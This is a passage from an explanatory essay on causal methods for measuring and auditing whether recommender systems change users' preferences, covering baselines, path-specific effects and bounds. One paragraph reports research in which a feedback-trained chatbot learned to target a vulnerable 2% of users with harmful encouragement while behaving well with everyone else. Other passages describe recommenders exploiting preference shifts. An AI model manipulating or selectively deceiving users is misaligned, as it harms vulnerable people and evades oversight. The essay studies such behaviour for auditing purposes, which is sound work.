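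The range is narrower when readers' choices are more predictable, because fewer of them can differ between the two worlds. If 90% of readers chose politics when it was listed first and 80% when it was listed second, between 70% and 90% would choose the same newsletter either way. The objective, without the sponsor's payment, would then lie between 0.7 and 0.9.

### Whether independence assumptions help

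Farquhar and colleagues write that these effects become identifiable with further assumptions "like counterfactual independence". They cite Robins and Richardson's *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (2010), which compares classes of causal model and their independence assumptions. Their claim is true for a single decision, where cross-world independence gave us the 28%, but not in general once there is a recanting witness.

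The newsletter example shows why. Its only noise is whatever determines a reader's choice of newsletter, so its noise terms are trivially independent, yet the objective could be 1 or 0. The objective depends on how a single variable, the newsletter, would respond to the same noise under two actions, and this is not settled by knowing that the noise in one variable is unrelated to the noise in another.

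Avin and colleagues' proof also uses models with independent noise. They extend the pair of models they used for joint outcomes, and the path-specific probability of interest is 100% in one and 83% in the other. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, likewise say that independent errors are generally not enough when there is a witness. In *Mediation analysis in longitudinal intervention studies with an ordinal treatment-dependent confounder*, the independence assumptions leave only one unknown, the joint distribution of the witness's two potential values.

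An analyst could fill that gap by assuming that the two values are independent. In the newsletter example, the objective would then be 0.5. But independence means that a reader who would choose politics from one list is no more likely than anyone else to choose it from the other, which is hard to believe if readers have any interest in politics or sport.

In some settings, it is more plausible to assume that the action changes the witness by the same amount for everyone with the same recorded traits. If a recommendation always adds two columns to a reader's weekly total, someone who would read five without it would read seven with it, so we can calculate either number from the other. Le and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and it can't hold for a yes-or-no choice that some readers change and others don't.

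Monotonicity also helps. If listing politics first never turns anybody from politics to sport, and half the readers choose politics under each order, then nobody changes newsletter and the objective is 1. With more than two options, monotonicity may leave the objective undetermined. Suppose readers choose between no politics newsletter, a weekly one and a daily one, and the action never makes anyone choose a less frequent one. A reader's two choices can then combine in six ways, and the share of readers making each combination is unknown. The shares choosing each option under each action give only five independent equations for these six unknowns. The study with the ordinal confounder has a three-level witness of this kind, and treats the remaining unknown as a *sensitivity parameter*, a number that the analyst varies to see how the answer changes.

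### What a simulator adds

In a simulation, the designer can see what a reader chooses under each of two actions, because the computer saves the random numbers that produced the reader's year and reuses them with a different action. The four steps above then give a single score.

But that score can depend on an arbitrary coding choice. One programmer might have a simulated reader pick politics when a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.5. Another might have the reader pick the first newsletter on the list when the number is below 0.5. Both programs reproduce all the company's data and would correctly predict every experiment, but the objective is 1 under the politics rule and 0 under the list rule.

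A simulator supplies the functions and the noise, including how a person's noise under one action relates to their noise under another. Each score is correct for the simulated readers, but its correctness for real readers depends on the programmer's reasons for choosing one rule over the other, which must come from knowledge of how people choose.

### Splitting the action in two

The analyst can avoid further assumptions by asking a slightly different question. A recommendation might both move a column to the top of the screen and praise it, and a future version of the app could do either without the other. *Separable effects*, an idea that goes back to Robins and Richardson's paper, are the effects of such components. They concern what would happen to people in one world, where the app moves the column but doesn't praise it, so a trial could measure them.

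The analyst may even be able to predict the trial's result from existing data. Suppose 50% of readers prefer commentary when the app recommends a column and 30% when it doesn't. The share who open the column is:

| | Column at the top, with praise | Column in its usual place, no praise |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who prefer commentary | 80% | 60% |
| Other readers | 40% | 20% |
| All readers | 60% | 32% |

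If position has no effect on preferences, and praise affects clicks only by changing preferences, then moving the column without praising it would leave 30% of readers preferring commentary. These readers would open the column 80% of the time and the others 40% of the time, so 52% of all readers would open it. Therefore, 20 of the 28 points in the recommendation's total effect would remain without the praise.

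The prediction also requires the analyst to have recorded any common causes of preferences and clicks. But if the company later runs the trial and 58% of readers open the column, the analyst will know that some assumption was wrong, whereas no trial can test cross-world independence in this way.

The approach depends on finding components that work through separate routes. If people come to like columns because they keep opening the ones at the top of the screen, then moving a column also changes preferences, and the trial's result includes that change. Splitting the system into components would not help in the newsletter example, because the order of the list affects preferences only by changing which newsletter people choose.

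### Borrowing a preference from someone else

If an analyst can't learn what Ruth herself would have preferred under the default, they can use the preference of a randomly chosen reader who had the default and shares her recorded traits. Effects defined by such random draws are called *interventional effects*. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* uses them because they remain identifiable when the treatment affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. The analyst still needs to have recorded the common causes, but doesn't need to know how one person's outcomes in two worlds are related.

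In the newsletter example, half of the borrowed preferences are for politics and half are for sport, whatever newsletter the reader gets, so the score is 0.5 in both populations. Experiments identify this score, but it does not measure the same thing as the original objective. Even the default order scores only 0.5, although everyone who sees it ends up with a newsletter they like. With the sponsor's 0.1 points, listing politics first scores 0.6, so the system would accept the offer in both populations, including the one where it should refuse under the original objective.

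Two of the three practical methods that Farquhar and colleagues suggest also draw the baseline preference from a forecast based on the person's current state. This still removes the control incentive, because the action can't influence the draw. But it loses the connection between a particular person's preferences and the rest of their life.

Losing that connection can also mislead an auditor. In *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, Miles (2022) proposes that a measure of an indirect effect should be zero if no individual has an indirect effect. He shows that, without stronger assumptions, interventional indirect effects can be nonzero even when no individual has one.

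Suppose recommending a commentary column leads half of readers to turn on notifications. These readers come to prefer commentary, but the notifications would lead them to open the column whatever they preferred. The other half still prefer news reports and ignore the column, though they would open it if they preferred commentary. Without the recommendation, nobody prefers commentary or sees the column. So the change in preferences does not cause any reader to open the column.

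Suppose everyone who got the recommendation now has a preference drawn at random from that same group, half of whom prefer commentary. Half of the readers without notifications, or 25% of all readers, will open the column. If the preferences are drawn from people who got no recommendation, none of the readers without notifications will open it. The interventional effect through preferences is therefore 25 percentage points, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the app was profiting from changing what people want.

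### Recanting twins

A more recent approach draws the witness, rather than the preference, at random from similar people, and only for one path at a time. Díaz (2022) introduced this approach in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*. In the newsletter example, each reader's *recanting twin* is a newsletter drawn at random from those that similar readers choose under a given order.

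To measure the newsletter's direct effect on the reward, the analyst lets the order change the reader's own newsletter while the reader's preference develops from the twin. To measure the effect that goes through preferences, the analyst lets the reader's own newsletter shape the preference while the app delivers the twin. Neither newsletter has to take two values at once. The analyst still has to assume that the noise terms are independent and that the data include every common cause.

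If a path is missing for every individual, for example because newsletters never affect anyone's preferences, its recanting-twin effect is zero. The separate path effects don't generally add up to the total effect, so an additional term accounts for the difference. *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (2024) extends the method to policies that adjust each person's treatment from its current level, such as cutting everybody's recommended columns by a fifth.

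But an effect of zero doesn't show that a path is missing. In the population that chooses by position, listing politics first loses the app a full point per reader because the new newsletter doesn't match the old preference. The app regains that point when preferences adjust to the new newsletter. Yet the recanting-twin effects of both paths are zero, as they are in the population that ignores the order.

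Le and colleagues compared the twin effects with *natural* effects, which use the same person's values throughout, to see how often the twin effects mislead. In simulations with a continuous witness, mediator and outcome, the two methods ranked the paths differently in 37.5% of settings. They gave opposite signs in 8.1% of settings for the path straight from the witness to the outcome, and in 18.8% for the path that continued through the mediator. When the witness and outcome were binary, the methods ranked the paths differently in 56.2% of settings and gave opposite signs for these two paths in 24.1% and 36.7%, respectively. Most of the opposite signs in the binary case involved small differences, typically below 0.05.

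The rankings tended to disagree more often when the witness's two potential values were negatively correlated, as in the population that chooses by position. An analyst cannot estimate this correlation from any data, and the additional term in the decomposition didn't predict where the disagreements would occur. For binary outcomes, Le and colleagues derive limits on the difference between the two kinds of effect, which can be estimated from data.

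The two kinds of effect are equal if the outcome follows a linear model in which the witness and the mediator don't interact. This condition is unlikely to hold for a recommender, because its reward usually depends on whether what it offers matches what the person wants, which is the kind of interaction the condition rules out.

### When nobody recorded the witness

Some path-specific effects are easier to identify because the witness keeps the same value throughout. Suppose an auditor wants to know how much an app gains when a recommendation directly changes people's preferences, with the ordinary state left as it would be under the default. Under cross-world independence and the usual conditions about confounding and overlap, the average reward in that situation is

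$$\sum_{s,z} E[R \mid s, z, \bar a]\; P(z \mid s, a)\; P(s \mid \bar a)$$

The action $a$ appears only where preferences respond to it. Subtracting the average reward under the default gives the effect.

The formula requires data on the witness, which the app may never record. For example, the witness may be how much Ruth trusts the assistant. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) shows how to use two indirect measurements instead. For trust, these could be a survey answer and the number of times Ruth gives the assistant a thumbs-up. The auditor has to assume that, once we know her trust, the survey answer is unrelated to the recommendation, the thumbs-ups and her later preferences. The auditor also has to assume that, once we know her trust and the recommendation, the thumbs-ups are unrelated to her later preferences and the reward.

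The measurements must also vary enough with trust. If trust has three levels, each measurement needs at least three possible values. The auditor then looks for a *bridge function*, which turns survey answers into numbers. Among people with the same preferences under the default, the average of these numbers must equal the average reward at every level of trust. Another bridge function accounts for how preferences respond to the recommendation. If such functions exist, the auditor can calculate the effect without observing trust.

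Wu and colleagues still assume cross-world independence, and they stress that the witness has the same value for a given individual both times it appears in their effect. Computing the path-specific objective requires Ruth's trust after the recommendation and her trust after the default, and even a perfect measurement would supply only one of these.

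## Using an estimated baseline that cannot be checked

No study can confirm what Ruth herself would have preferred without the assistant, but a designer may not need to know. The designer wants a system that gains nothing by changing people, and a baseline can be good enough for that even if it is wrong. An auditor has to report how much the assistant changed people, so any error in the baseline becomes an error in the report.

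### A wrong baseline can still remove the incentive

Farquhar and colleagues concede that their estimates of baseline preferences will sometimes be inaccurate. They point out that inaccurate estimates still remove the control incentive, provided that the system's action can't affect the estimates, even indirectly.

A comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) illustrates this with an app that suggests five posts one after another. Readers leave the first time they don't click. They click on a cat post 50% of the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but anyone who does becomes fond enough of pandas to click on all the rest. Five panda posts therefore earn an average of 2 clicks and five cat posts earn 0.97, so a system that maximises clicks shows pandas. If the designer instead scores posts by readers' initial preferences, every panda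 post is treated as having a 40% chance of a click. The five panda posts then score 0.66, and the system shows cats.

Suppose the designer wrongly sets the baseline by assuming that new readers click on panda posts 60% of the time. Panda posts then score 1.38, so the system shows them, and some readers become fonder of pandas as a result. The posts would have scored 1.38 even if they had changed nobody's preferences, so the system shows the wrong posts but still has no incentive to look for posts that change people.

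### Two tests of rough baselines

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the idea on an agent that has to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent scored as if the person stays where they are would earn nothing on the short path, so it takes the long path and earns 1. With an explicit penalty of 11 for pushing, the ordinary agent would have ended up with −1 and the other agent with 1.

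They then made the second agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person by accident. When that happened, the agent took the short path, and its average return rose to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to changes it didn't seek. This adaptation is less reassuring when someone's preferences have changed. A recommender trained this way has no incentive to give Ruth a taste for columns, but if it does so by accident, it will exploit that taste.

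The second test was the simulation mentioned earlier, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. Recommenders serve ten types of user with ten kinds of article, and users who click come back more often. The training procedure regularly replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best, which rewards them for making users predictable. Farquhar and colleagues tried three baselines:

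- the preferences users would have had with random recommendations
- a rule that each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step
- the preferences users started with

Over 100 runs, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, the random one by slightly more than the others. They did little harm to accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. The similar results from such different baselines suggest that a baseline doesn't have to be accurate to help.

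Preferences still drifted, as they did even under random recommendations. An accurate recommender shows people the same topic more often, which in this simulation strengthens their interest in it. An older technique, which moves recommenders between groups of users at every step, looked effective at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate and preferences drifted more, so a short test would have been misleading.

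### Influence without an incentive

Safety still depends on preferences being stable when nothing deliberately influences them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences might be stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions, but concede that this is hard to prove. Stability could fail, for example, if the content someone finds most interesting, given their current views, also radicalises them.

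A wrong baseline can add to this problem. Suppose the designer forecasts that 70% of readers would prefer commentary after a year with the list, when the true figure is 40%. A system scored on that forecast may recommend columns to nearly everyone, and 60% of readers may then come to prefer commentary, even though changing their preferences does not raise its score. A designer who compares the forecast with readers' preferences in December will find it only 10 points too high, because the recommendations have moved their preferences towards it.

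Armstrong and Gorman identify a different problem when a system has to learn from data how preferences affect behaviour. In their example, a mobile game matches new players with a stronger opponent who carries a flashy, expensive mace. The mace is no better than a cheaper sword, but the new players come to overrate it and buy one. They also start learning to fight with a mace. To remove the system's incentive to mislead players, the designer has it predict purchases as if their opinions of the weapons had not changed.

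In the data, however, the players who overrate the mace are always the ones who have begun learning to use it, so the system can predict purchases equally well from opinions or skills. If it relies on skills, holding opinions fixed makes no difference to its predictions, and it will keep matching new players with opponents who carry maces. To separate the two causes, the designer would need data on players who learned to use a mace without overrating it.

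The researchers who developed the incentive analysis agreed that a system could still influence people as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the danger is greater, because the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating people deliberately.

### Training against a learned model of people

Carroll and colleagues used their learned model of users in 2022 to train recommenders as well as to evaluate them. An unpenalised recommender maximised long-run engagement. A penalised one maximised the sum of three scores, which rated the items users chose by their current preferences, by their starting preferences, and by the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. The researchers trained each kind twice, once on the simulated users themselves and once on the learned model. They then calculated the sum of the three scores exactly, and compared it with the learned model's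 estimate:

| Recommender | Trained on | True score | Learned model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | Simulated users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Unpenalised | Learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised | Simulated users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Penalised | Learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty raised the true score from 6.33 to 16.05 but reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The higher score is not surprising, since the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it. It is more impressive that the recommender trained only on the learned model scored 15.52 with the simulated users, which is nearly as high.

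The learned model overrated the unpenalised recommenders, but it correctly placed both well below the penalised ones. It reversed the order of the two penalised recommenders, whose true scores were close. So a designer may be able to use an estimated baseline to see that one system changes people much more than another, but not to choose between two similar systems.

Training a system on a learned model can also make the model's errors worse, because training favours whatever the model overestimates. Suppose a designer compares 100 policies that all have a true score of 40, using estimates with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will be about 52 or 53 on average, and the designer will choose that policy although it is no better than the others.

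The results in the table fit this pattern. The learned model overrated the unpenalised recommender by 2.58 when that recommender was trained on the simulated users and by 3.81 when it was trained on the model. The model underrated the penalised recommender by 1.18 after training on the simulated users and by 0.37 after training on the model. In both comparisons, training on the model made the model's estimate more favourable relative to the recommender's actual score, although four recommenders are not much evidence.

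Errors can also enter through Carroll and colleagues' training procedure, in which the model repeatedly re-estimates a user's starting preferences from their interactions with the recommender so far, then uses those estimates to work out the baseline. If the model were perfect, the recommender couldn't push these estimates in a chosen direction on average. But if the model is flawed, the recommender might learn to show items that make users look as if they had always liked what it recommends. The baseline would then depend indirectly on the system's actions, which Farquhar and colleagues rule out.

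Training can teach a system to exploit weaknesses that affect very few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, only 2% of the users would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information, encouraged them, and behaved properly with everyone else. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. These experiments concerned ratings rather than baselines, but a system could similarly exploit a baseline that is wrong for 2% of readers, and a check on averages would probably miss it.

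One defence is to penalise a system for relying on predictions with high estimated uncertainty, as *DARLR* (2025) does for a recommender trained in a learned model of its users. The penalty won't catch wrong predictions whose estimated uncertainty is low, which are likely when two accounts of Ruth fit the logs equally well.

### What each objective requires

A designer can also choose an objective that depends less on unknown facts. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives in 2024. One is the objective mentioned earlier that weights rewards by the distribution of preferences under inaction. They call it the *natural-shifts reward*:

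$$\max_\pi\; E_\pi\left[\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\; R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $R_\theta$ is the reward according to someone with preferences $\theta$, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the system's action at time $t$. The formula uses only the group distribution under inaction, so a trial can supply the baseline.

Their *ParetoUD* rule requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences that the person could come to have:

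$$E_\pi\left[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right] \;\geq\; E_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\left[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right] \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

The designer picks one of the passing policies that can't be made better for some preferences without becoming worse for others. A faster search function for the news app might pass, but recommending columns would fail if people who prefer reports would rather have the list.

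| Objective | Preferences used for scoring | What the analyst has to know about preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Those the person had at the start | One measurement before the system acts |
| Natural-shifts reward | The range found in a group under inaction | Preferences over time in a comparable group without the system |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | How each set would rate the results of the system and of inaction |
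| Exact path-specific objective | The same person's, under a default action | How that person's outcomes under two actions go together, which no experiment shows |

The objectives that are easier to estimate have other faults. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that follows his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him writing after he comes to hate it. The natural-shifts reward can have the same result, because without the assistant he would have kept wanting to be a poet.

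ParetoUD avoids this because the Derek who hates poetry also has a veto, but it can rule out almost every policy. In another of their examples, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who would then want to see more conspiracy theories. The uninfluenced Bob would object, so the only policy that passes is to do nothing. The rule also requires the analyst to know how people would rate outcomes under preferences that perhaps nobody in the data has ever had.

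The natural-shifts reward seems the most practical of the four for a designer who can run a trial, because it lets preferences develop and doesn't require an untestable assumption about individuals. The designer still has to watch for side effects.

### Judging a claim that an AI changed its users

An auditor can't choose an easier objective, because the claim is about what happened to people. Suppose a regulator says that an assistant may change the preferences of at most 30% of its users, and an auditor has to decide whether the news app complies. The auditor could go through the following steps:

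1. **Target.** Decide which quantity the rule limits. Here it is the share of individual readers whom the assistant changed, which is different from the average effect of 20 points. Suppose for now that the rule counts only readers who turned towards commentary.
2. **Baseline.** Specify the alternative and the starting date. The auditor compares the assistant with the plain list from each reader's first day.
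3. **Measurement.** Check that the data record preferences. The auditor uses the December survey rather than clicks.
4. **Assignment.** Find out how readers came to have the assistant. The company assigned it by coin toss in a trial, and also has logs in which the app chose who got recommendations.
5. **Assumptions.** List what the data can't confirm. The auditor assumes that readers don't affect one another, that the survey means the same to both groups, and that the trial and the logs cover the same kind of people.
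6. **Bounds.** Calculate every value that the data and assumptions allow. The trial and the logs together allow anything from 20% to 54%, before adding a margin for sampling error.
7. **Sensitivity.** Work out how far each assumption could fail before the verdict changes.

The limit of 30% falls inside the range, so the auditor can't say whether the company complied. Nothing in the data makes the middle of the range more likely than the ends, so the midpoint of 37% is not a best estimate. Under monotonicity, the assumption that the assistant never turns anyone away from commentary, the answer would be 20% and the company would pass, but only because of that assumption.

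The range also depends on how the rule is worded. If the rule counts readers whom the assistant turned in either direction, the range is 20–88%. The average effect is fixed at 20 points, so if the assistant turned 54% of readers towards commentary, it must have turned 34% away, for a total of 88%.

More informative data could show whether the company complies. Suppose a January survey identifies 36% of readers who would prefer commentary in December with either the assistant or the list, and another 36% who would not prefer it with either. The assistant can't have changed the preferences of anyone in these two groups, so it changed at most the remaining 28%, counting changes both toward and away from commentary. The company would then comply under either reading of the rule.

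If better data aren't available, the regulator has to decide whether the company must prove that its assistant changed at most 30% of readers or the regulator must prove that it changed more. Neither could prove its case with the existing data. The regulator could instead limit the average effect, which a trial can measure, but that rule wouldn't limit how many people the assistant changes.

#### If the auditor has only the logs

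Without a trial, the auditor has to allow for hidden confounding. In the logs, 66% of readers with recommendations prefer commentary, compared with 34% of those without, so the first group is 1.94 times as likely to prefer it. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, show how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain such a ratio. Let $r$ be the most that any category of the hidden trait is over-represented among readers with recommendations, as a ratio. Let $q$ be the largest ratio between the chances of preferring commentary in two categories of the trait, among readers with the same treatment. The true ratio is then at least

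$$1.94 \Big/ \frac{r\,q}{r + q - 1}$$

If $r$ and $q$ are equal, both must be at least 3.3 to explain the whole association, a threshold called the *E-value*. In the example, curious readers are four times as common among those with recommendations, so $r = 4$. They are at most 1.67 times as likely as settled readers to prefer commentary, so $q = 1.67$. Adjusting for curiosity could therefore reduce the ratio to 1.36 but not to 1. The true ratio is 1.5. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* advises researchers to discuss which hidden causes they have in mind and to compare the E-value with the strength of measured causes.

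This shows that recommendations have an average effect, but not whether they changed more than 30% of readers. For that, the auditor can use a method from Peña (2023), in *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies*. Let $m_1$ be the lowest chance of preferring commentary with recommendations in any hidden group of readers, and let $M_0$ be the highest chance without them. Half the readers got recommendations, so the share whom recommendations turned towards commentary is at least

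$$(0.33 + 0.5\,m_1) - (0.17 + 0.5\,M_0)$$

The first bracket is the lowest possible share of readers who would prefer commentary if everyone got recommendations, and the second is the highest possible share if nobody did. The 0.33 and 0.17 come from the logs, but the auditor has to choose $m_1$ and $M_0$.

| Hidden confounding | $m_1$ | $M_0$ | Share turned towards commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.34 | 32–66% |
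| Very slight | 0.64 | 0.36 | 30–66% |
| Curious and settled readers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 16–66% |

An auditor who assumed no hidden confounding would report that the company had broken the 30% limit. But that finding no longer holds if $m_1$ is only two points lower and $M_0$ two points higher. Real differences between curious and settled readers are much larger than that, so the logs alone don't justify reporting a breach.
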